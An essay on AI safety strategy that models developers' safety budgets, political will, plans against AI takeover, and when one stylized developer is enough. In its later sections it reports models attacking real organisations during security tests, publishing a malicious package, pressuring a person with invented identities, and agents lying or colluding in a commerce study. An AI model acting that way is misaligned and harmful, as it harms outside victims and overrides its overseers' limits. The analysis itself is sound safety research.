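In June 2026, Shlegeris explained when it makes sense to think of a developer as having a safety budget. In his model, people who want more safety can either invent techniques that achieve more within the same budget or persuade the developer to increase it.

The model suits a reasonable developer, which looks for the measures that reduce risk with the least sacrifice. It can also suit a developer that doesn't care much about safety but employs people who do. If those employees threaten to quit, the developer may accept a certain amount of delay and let them choose which safety measures to use it for.

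Oddly, a reasonable developer may spend more on safety when its capabilities improve, because extra speed is worth less to a company that already has plenty. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking.

The model fails for a developer that adopts safety measures to satisfy somebody else. Suppose two companies will each give up 6% of their speed. The first wants to reduce risk, and the second wants to please a regulator. They can choose from these measures, whose benefits add up:

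| Measure | Loss of speed | Cut in risk | Value in pleasing the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI used inside the company | 2% | 4 points | 1 |
| Longer testing | 4% | 6 points | 2 |
| Filters on the public product | 3% | 2 points | 4 |
| A detailed public report | 3% | 1 point | 5 |

The first company chooses monitoring and testing, which cut its risk by 10 points, and the second chooses filters and a report, which cut its risk by 3. If researchers halve the amount that testing slows development, the first company gets the same safety while giving up less speed, but the second still chooses filters and a report. A strategist who knew only that the average company gave up 6% of its speed would miss that the two companies choose different measures and that the improvement in testing helps only the first.

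A company may want to please its employees and outside assessors as well as regulators. Employees may have strong opinions about safety that they haven't thought through, and assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, and companies lobby to change them.

A legal limit on total risk would in theory solve this problem, because the company would have to find the most efficient ways to reduce risk. Shlegeris doubts that such a limit will be imposed. He expects companies to create roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and he thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than argue about which figure to allow. If a company were assessed as meeting a legal risk limit, he would suspect that the assessment was wrong.

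He suggests pressing such a company for particular measures, and considering what each one costs, how easily outsiders can check it, and who else supports it. Researchers can also look for methods that work even when the company using them isn't very committed. A reader warned that cheap safeguards may not last, because AI is getting better at hacking and many safeguards are software that an AI can attack.

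### Whose political will?

Strategists also sort plans by political will, meaning how hard people with power are trying to reduce the risk. Marsh's Plans A to D range from an international agreement to a race whose leader doesn't worry about alignment. *AI 2040* has similar plans, but its Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects. Marsh's Plan B, in which the US government would "burn the lead", becomes Plan C, and the leading company does it instead. *AI 2040* also includes a Plan S, an indefinite halt.

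*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises estimates in which "takeoff" means the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the longer lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
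| C+: buy time with domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses some of its lead for safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, made the estimates in the middle two columns and is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors, all of whom think Plan D is the most likely.

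Lifland estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points, and moving from Plan D to Plan A would raise it by 47. A campaign for Plan A could therefore do as much good as a campaign for Plan C even if it were only about a third as likely to succeed.

Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor, once put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*. The authors disagree more about Plan C as the scenario depicts it. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover there at about 20%, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 70%.

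*The current bottleneck is political will* objects that this framework treats political will as fixed, when people can change it by talking to policymakers. It counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Only about three had gone much further than that. At least a third of the policymakers its author had met in international forums had never really discussed the subject with anyone.

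Political will is also hard to place on a single scale, because it belongs to different actors in different plans. In Plan A, it belongs to governments, which impose the same limits on every developer. In Plans C and D, it belongs mainly to the leading company, whose rivals may not share it.

Suppose three equally advanced companies spend 20%, 1% and 0.5% of their resources on safety. The first behaves roughly as companies do in Plan C, and the second meets the minimum for Plan D. The third falls below that minimum, into what *AI 2040* calls Plan E. Their average is about 7%, which describes none of them. Unless a rule binds all three, it makes more sense to ask how willing each company is to invest in safety than how willing the world is as a whole.

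A determined enough government could impose its own will on the companies. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it might do this by taking them over, especially if voters disliked them. The reader also doubted that politicians would come to see AI and competition with China as one problem by 2028, which the plan seems to require.

### Four mixes of developers

The best safety plan depends on how care and capability are distributed among developers, and four mixes cover many of the possibilities. In the first, a careful leader is 18 months ahead. In the second, the leader is careless and the companies behind it are more careful. In the third, a careful company, a moderately careful one and a careless one are equally capable. In the fourth, a careful leader is only three months ahead of a developer in a rival country.

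The industry at the end of 2026 is probably closest to the third mix, since different tests rank different American companies first. It also partly resembles the fourth, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

No published source makes this comparison, so these recommendations are inferences from the arguments of Shlegeris, Marsh and others.

| Mix | Safety method to develop | Publish or keep | Where safety staff do most good | Standard or lead |
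|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader far ahead | The best, even if slow | Publish safety methods, keep what helps rivals catch up | At the leader, then at outside evaluators | A standard for the leader now and its rivals later |
| Careless leader | The cheapest | Publish ready-to-use tools | A few inside the leader, the rest making tools for them | A standard that outsiders can check |
| Level developers, mixed care | Cheap enough for all of them | Publish, and copy one another's practices | Inside the careless company | A standard aimed at the worst |
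| Careful leader, close foreign rival | Quick methods now, and ways to verify a deal | Publish safety methods, open other research only under a deal | In government and on verification | A joint standard |

### The best method or the cheapest

Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a middling one 20% and a careless one 40%, and their failures are independent. Researchers can develop either a thorough method, which halves a developer's risk but takes six months to apply, or a quick one, which cuts it by a fifth and takes a week. In the first two mixes, only the leader's AI is powerful enough to be dangerous for now. The foreign rival in the fourth mix is a middling developer.

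| Mix | No new method | Thorough method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader far ahead | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Careless leader | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| Level developers, mixed care | 57% | 57% | 47% |
| Careful leader, close foreign rival | 28% | 28% | 23% |

The thorough method helps only in the first mix, where a careful leader with 18 months to spare can wait six. The careless leader in the second mix won't wait. In the third, even the careful company can't stop for six months without losing its place, and in the fourth, the leader's three-month lead is too short. The quick method helps in every mix, assuming every developer adopts it.

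Researchers usually have to choose a project years before they know what the mix of developers will be. If the leader were certain to be either careful and far ahead or careless, the thorough method would be the better choice only if the first case were at least 73% likely. The threshold is this high because the quick method removes 8 points of risk when the leader is careless, whereas the thorough method removes only 3 points more than the quick one when the leader is careful and far ahead.

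Real projects are harder to classify than this, and a thorough method may become quick once somebody works out how to do it. The result would also change if the quick method stopped working on more capable AI, which is one reason to keep doing some slower research.

The alignment roadmap in *AI 2040* depends on how much time is available. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes it as a plan for one AI company, covering how long to keep scaling up and how to reach the point where humans no longer manage everything. In a discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author explains that the section on handing over to AI assumes Plan C, which allows much less time than Plan A. Under Plan A, many people would have years to study AI of roughly human ability before handing over.

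In the fourth mix, researchers can also work on ways to verify an agreement. If each country could confirm that the other had paused for six months, neither would have to trust the other's developer to be careful. Both developers could then use the thorough method, and the total risk would fall to 14.5%.

### What to publish

A careful developer that is far ahead loses little by publishing a safety method, and its rivals gain more than a year to learn how to use it. It should be slower to publish anything that would help them catch up, because it needs its lead to carry out the thorough method. Some findings improve safety and also help rivals catch up. For example, a better way to make AI follow instructions may also make it a better product.

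If the leader is careless, a careful company further back should publish its safety methods and make them easy to use, because keeping them secret does nothing to make the leader's models safer. A research paper may not be enough. *The current bottleneck is political will* says that more than a year after the paper on constitutional classifiers, which help block dangerous uses of AI, nobody had released a ready-to-use version. Safety teams at smaller companies may have only a handful of people, so the essay proposes a shared library of safety tools that Mistral or Chinese developers could easily adopt.

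The same library would help developers who are level with each other, and they could also copy what their rivals already do. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. According to the essay, a company that adopted every good practice found at any of the companies would score 59%. Even the best company could therefore improve a lot without any new research. Readers couldn't tell this from the average score, which doesn't show whether the companies are good at the same things or at different ones.

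A close foreign rival makes it harder to decide what to publish. In Plan A, developers in every participating country would publish almost all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan because it is the main way the countries would decide how to regulate AI. As in Gan's model, openness ends the contest only if every developer publishes. If the leader published alone, it would give away its three-month advantage and get nothing in return.

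Readers of *AI 2040* had doubts even about mutual openness. One pointed out that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. Another noted that openness conflicts with keeping hackers out and can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake. Publishing safety methods carries less of this risk, so the careful leader needn't wait for a deal before publishing them.

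### Where safety staff do most good

Safety staff can do the most good at a careful leading developer if it still needs people to apply the thorough method. Once it has hundreds of them, one more person adds little there and might do more at an outside organisation that checks how the company uses its lead. AI can also do safety work. A reply to *The Checklist* suggests using huge amounts of AI labour to gain time, for instance by demonstrating dangers so that other people are more willing to support coordination.

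At a leading developer that is careless about safety, the first few worried employees matter much more than the next few. Without them, nobody may install the quick safety method, but once it is running, extra staff can only improve it. Other worried people can help more from outside, by building tools that the insiders can run with little computing power. An employee who resigns in protest may alert the public, but if only ten people were doing this work, the resignation also removes a tenth of the company's safety staff.

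Safety staff should also be spread unevenly when developers are about equally advanced. In the example above, the total risk is 57%. It falls to 51% if only the careless company adopts the quick method, and to 56% if only the careful company does. Someone who could get the method adopted at either company would therefore reduce risk about six times as much at the careless one. But the careful company is probably more willing to adopt it, and a new employee who is more than six times as likely to succeed there would be expected to reduce risk more by joining it.

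Safety researchers usually can't work for a developer in a rival country, so in the fourth mix many would do more good in government. Marsh argues that the US government has very few people who understand AGI. It would also need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors to convert data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones.

Protecting the leader's models from theft would also help preserve its lead. Marsh warns that very strong security has drawbacks, because it makes AI progress less visible to outsiders. A developer also has less reason to rush if it expects rivals to steal its models.

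### A minimum standard or a longer lead

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends both standards and "successful-but-careful AI projects", along with alignment research and information security. It acknowledges that these projects are highly controversial. People with limited influence may have to choose between promoting a standard and helping one developer extend its lead.

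If a careful leader is already 18 months ahead, it has enough time to apply a safety method that takes six months, and a longer lead wouldn't help. A standard could commit the leader to using the method and require its rivals to do the same before their AI becomes as powerful. The leader would know best what the standard should contain, but it would also be tempted to write one that its rivals found especially hard to meet.

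Giving a careless leader a longer lead helps only if it is careless because its rivals are pressuring it. Strategists could instead help a careful company overtake it, but the two would be level for a while, which the race models suggest is dangerous. A standard looks safer, as long as it requires specific measures that outsiders can check. Otherwise the careless company will do whatever pleases the regulator, like the second company in the safety budget example.

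When developers are evenly matched, the choice is closer. Suppose a standard cuts the careless company's risk from 40% to 20%. The total risk then falls from 57% to 42%. If the careful company could get far ahead, the total would fall to 10%, because the others' AI wouldn't be dangerous yet. Trying to give it that lead would therefore be better than the standard if the attempt had more than about a 31% chance of success and did no harm when it failed.

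The careful company would need to gain a lead of more than a year over two rivals that are level with it. That lead would be hard to gain, and trying could easily make the rivals race harder. Governments would also have to pick the right company when several claim to be the careful one. A standard with a 50% chance of becoming law would be as good as an attempt to gain that lead with a 15% chance of success.

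When the close rival is foreign, a domestic standard doesn't bind it, and the effect of a longer lead is uncertain. Marsh notes that the United States could use a longer lead for safety, and that China would be more willing to make a deal if it expected to lose. But the United States might be less willing if it expected to win. Chip export controls are one way to lengthen the lead, but they encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

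Under a joint standard, no one has to decide who should win. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a limit on capability that two countries would raise at the same rate. Existing companies would still train the models, and each country would inspect the other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

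China might sign an agreement to enforce a tie because it is currently behind. As the gap closes, China has less reason to sign and the United States has more. A strategist judging when both would sign therefore needs to know how far apart the two leading developers are and how far apart each government thinks they are.

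## When one stylized developer is enough

For some questions, one imagined developer is a better choice than several real ones. A strategist asking whether a new training method makes AI more honest, for example, doesn't need to know which company is in second place. Adding real companies to a model also means guessing a lot about each of them.

### The same failure at four companies

Frontier developers train similar neural networks on similar text and correct their behaviour in similar ways, so they run into many of the same problems. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing less reliable whichever company does it.

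Some unusual evidence for this argument emerged by accident in 2026. Between 30 July and 18 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the failures in the four announcements to one source, Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models and had worked for all four companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real web address, and that the models had been given internet access by mistake. Some models then attacked the real site. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced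 simulations, and the site's security was so weak that most frontier models could easily break in.

The announcements are therefore weak evidence about how often AI models attack real targets, but they are fairly good evidence that the companies share a problem. Models from all four encountered the same mistake, and some from each company attacked.

The models differed in what they did next, even within one company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three Claude models that each behaved differently.

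- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and kept attacking.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python programmers use, and 15 real systems installed it. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

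Google's Gemini also stopped once it determined that its targets were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). On this evidence, Gemini behaved more like Anthropic's research model than Opus 4.7 did. But when Anthropic later reran the research model from various points in its attack, the model usually continued, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

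### One test on many models

Planned tests allow a better comparison than accidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models internet access, turned off some of their safety filters and told them to break into a simulated network. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that models took actions outside the limits of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).

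These figures make Anthropic look much worse than OpenAI, but the difference may come more from one model than from the company. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale among AI agents doing business by email. The share of emails containing misconduct, such as false claims or proposals to collude, ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across individual models. The standard deviation among models from the same developer averaged about 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the developers' averages was only 2.2 points.

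Averaging several versions smooths out their differences, which explains some of this contrast. If the choice of developer made no difference and each developer had four versions in the study, chance alone would typically spread the averages by about 10 / √4 = 5 points. The actual spread is smaller, so the study provides no evidence that some developers' models misbehave more than others', though it covers too few developers to rule that out.

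Models from different developers also respond to some of the same circumstances. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI in 35 scenarios, with 25 responses to each. Misconduct was typically most common when a model faced both a threat and an opportunity to act on it. With neither, it was close to zero for every developer's models.

The same training can affect models differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing, here writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Two models clearly showed the effect in both training runs, three showed it in one run, and seven didn't show it. The largest of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 235 billion parameters, was one of the two clear cases, while the smallest, with 4 billion, showed no effect. A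 researcher who had tested only one of these Qwen models would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other, even though the same company made both.

For technical questions like these, a strategist can often ignore which company made a model but still needs to look at more than one model.

### A leader far ahead of everyone else

Modeling one developer would also be enough if its rivals were too far behind to affect the outcome. No developer has such a lead at the end of 2026. Different tests rank different American companies first, and the best open-weight models are only about half a year behind on cybersecurity. One company could gain such a lead fairly quickly if AI sped up its research much more than its rivals' research.

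Even a long lead only postpones some of the problems that other developers cause. Suppose models above a certain capability level can help a novice make a biological weapon. A leader that is 18 months ahead reaches that level in January 2028 and protects its model well. Its rivals reach it in July 2029, and the risk then depends heavily on how well the least careful of them protects its model.

Modeling only the leading developer is more reasonable for AI takeover than for misuse, because the first system capable of takeover might determine the outcome before any other developer has such a system.

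### Does competition make developers alike?

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how competition could make firms predictable even if their managers had no idea what they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Those who get far will all be on that road. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict this without knowing anything about the travellers. Similarly, firms that happen to do what is profitable survive, and others imitate them.

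If investors and customers reward speed, Alchian's argument implies that the surviving AI developers will all be fast, whatever their founders intended. A strategist could then model one typical survivor. Developers have become more alike in some ways, since several have dropped bans on military use and weakened their safety pledges. These changes are unwelcome, but they would make the single-developer model more accurate.

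Unlike Alchian's travellers, who soon run out of petrol, AI developers can operate for a long time without making a profit. OpenAI has kept operating at a loss, and Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue. There are only about ten frontier developers, and very powerful AI may be a few years away or less, so too few developers may fail before then for the survivors to end up alike.

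A company also can't lose ground to its rivals over a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If carelessness lets a company grow 20% a year relative to its rivals but creates a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 77% chance that nothing has gone wrong after five years. In that case, the careless company is about two and a half times as large relative to its rivals as it was at the start, and they have good commercial reasons to copy it.

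### Similar policies, different practice

Developers' published safety frameworks are some evidence that developers have become alike, but the frameworks still differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them on nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven plan to protect their model weights from theft. Only eight say when they would stop developing a model, and only seven plan tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

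Developers' safety frameworks probably resemble each other more because of a shared template than because of competition. METR introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the next year, sixteen companies each promised to publish one. California and the EU have since issued guidance on what a framework should contain.

The policies also differ in which dangers they cover. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Cohere's covers malware and illegal discrimination.

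In METR's comparison, six of the twelve companies have all nine elements, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Yet Anthropic scored about twice as high as Meta in the 2026 AI Safety Index. METR also credits xAI with some accountability, although xAI's framework didn't name anyone to enforce it. A checklist can't show whether a company would do what its policy describes.

The accident at Irregular put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta through the same test of practice.

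- Anthropic found its incidents by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and published them on 30 July. After finding another, it searched about 481 million transcripts and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.
- OpenAI heard about its incident from Irregular on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) says, and published an account on 4 August.
- Meta disclosed its incident on 6 August and promised a report.
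- Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. A Google executive explained that the company hadn't disclosed them earlier because "the model acted appropriately", according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

Google has a partial defence, since Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies it broke into, while Claude took credentials and reached customer data. But Anthropic also said at first that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and concluded only after a longer investigation that its models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that suited the task. A strategist who knew only that the four policies had the same elements would have expected the four companies to respond similarly.

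### More unknowns than evidence

In a model with ten developers, each with its own level of care, capability, speed and safety budget, the strategist has to estimate 40 numbers. If each developer also responds differently to each of the other nine, there are 90 more to estimate. The evidence for most of these numbers is a few public statements and an index that covers nine companies.

When evidence about individual developers is poor, giving them all the same average estimate can be more accurate than estimating each one separately. Suppose a strategist estimates the risk from each of ten developers, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the true risks vary across developers with a standard deviation of 5 points. Using the separate estimates gives a typical error of 10 points. Using the average of the ten estimates for every developer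 reduces the typical error to about 5.7 points, because averaging cancels out most of the measurement error.

If the true risks instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average is typically wrong by about 19 points, and the separate estimates are much more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when the true differences are as large as the errors in measuring them. By this standard, the tiny gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the AI Safety Index doesn't justify treating them separately, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral probably does.

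A model with a single developer implicitly assumes that every company is equally careful and equally capable, which nobody has measured. The claim that xAI is less careful than Anthropic is vague, but it has better support than the claim that they are equally careful.

### Three questions

One agent can represent a group when its members respond alike, a policy affects them alike, each member's weight in the group stays stable, and they don't react to one another. These conditions hold to very different degrees for three questions about AI safety. The judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence above and the economists' results.

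| Question | Similar responses | Similar effect of the policy | Stable weights | No reaction to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a training method work? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much would a mandated audit lower risk? | No | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Should one company pause? | No | No | No | No |

One imagined developer is good enough for studying whether a training method works, because that depends on the models. Anthropic found, for example, that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in its models, and that result wouldn't change if a rival were catching up. Models from other companies might respond differently, so researchers should try the method on several. Differences between real companies matter when asking whether they would adopt the method.

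A mandated audit would affect careful and careless companies differently, but a strategist can usually account for that by modelling two types of developer. Some customers might also leave a company if an audit delayed its models, and companies might use the extra safety to go faster, as the labs in Gan's model do.

A pause by one company is designed to apply only to that company. It lets rivals gain ground, and its value depends on whether they pause too. A model with one developer has no rivals, so it can't be used to judge whether the pause is worthwhile.

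### Where to split

A reasonable rule is to start with one developer, split it into several that differ in the variable the policy acts on, and stop when further splitting no longer changes the advice. This rule is an inference from the economists' experience with simple and detailed models, and none of them states it in this form.

Suppose a government can afford one of two policies for an industry of five developers. It can audit them all and make each put in at least 6 units of safety effort, or fund free safety tools that add one unit of effort at every developer. As in the earlier example of unevenly spread effort, a developer that puts in s units has a risk of 0.4 × e^(−s/5), and failures are independent.

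| Model of the industry | Safety effort | No policy | Audit | Free tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 47% | 47% | 41% |
| Two types | 8, 8, 8, 3, 3 | 53% | 40% | 45% |
| Five separate developers | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 54% | 41% | 46% |

In the one-type model, every developer already meets the audit's minimum, so the audit has no effect and the strategist recommends free tools. Because the audit acts on safety effort, the strategist next splits the industry into careful and careless developers. In this model, the audit raises the careless developers' effort from 3 units to 6 and outperforms the free tools. Modelling all five developers separately changes each figure for the chance of at least one catastrophe by only about a percentage point, and the audit still outperforms the free tools, so the strategist can stop at two types.

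Splitting developers by the wrong variable would have been useless. Suppose the developers with efforts of 10, 6 and 2 are American and those with 8 and 4 are Chinese. Both countries average 6, so a model with one American type and one Chinese type gives the same figures as the one-type model and leads to the same bad advice. Debortoli and Galí reached a similar conclusion about households, that how two types differ matters more than having two. But for a limit on chip exports, nationality would be the obvious variable to try first.

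Once splitting developers into finer groups stops changing the advice, the strategist's time is better spent on the other assumptions. If the audit's minimum were 4 units instead of 6, the audit would leave a risk of 48% in the two-type model and 49% in the five-developer model, and free tools would then be better in both. The audit's strictness matters more here than further detail about the developers.

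The same rule works for a company considering a three-month pause, but the strategist has to model more than one developer. The pause uses up the company's lead, so the strategist should separate rivals that could catch up within three months from those that couldn't. Suppose four rivals are 2, 7, 8 and 9 months behind. Only the nearest could take first place during the pause, so the strategist needs to find out how careful that rival is and whether it would pause as well. The other three can be treated as one group, though an eight-month pause would require separating them because only some could catch up in that time.
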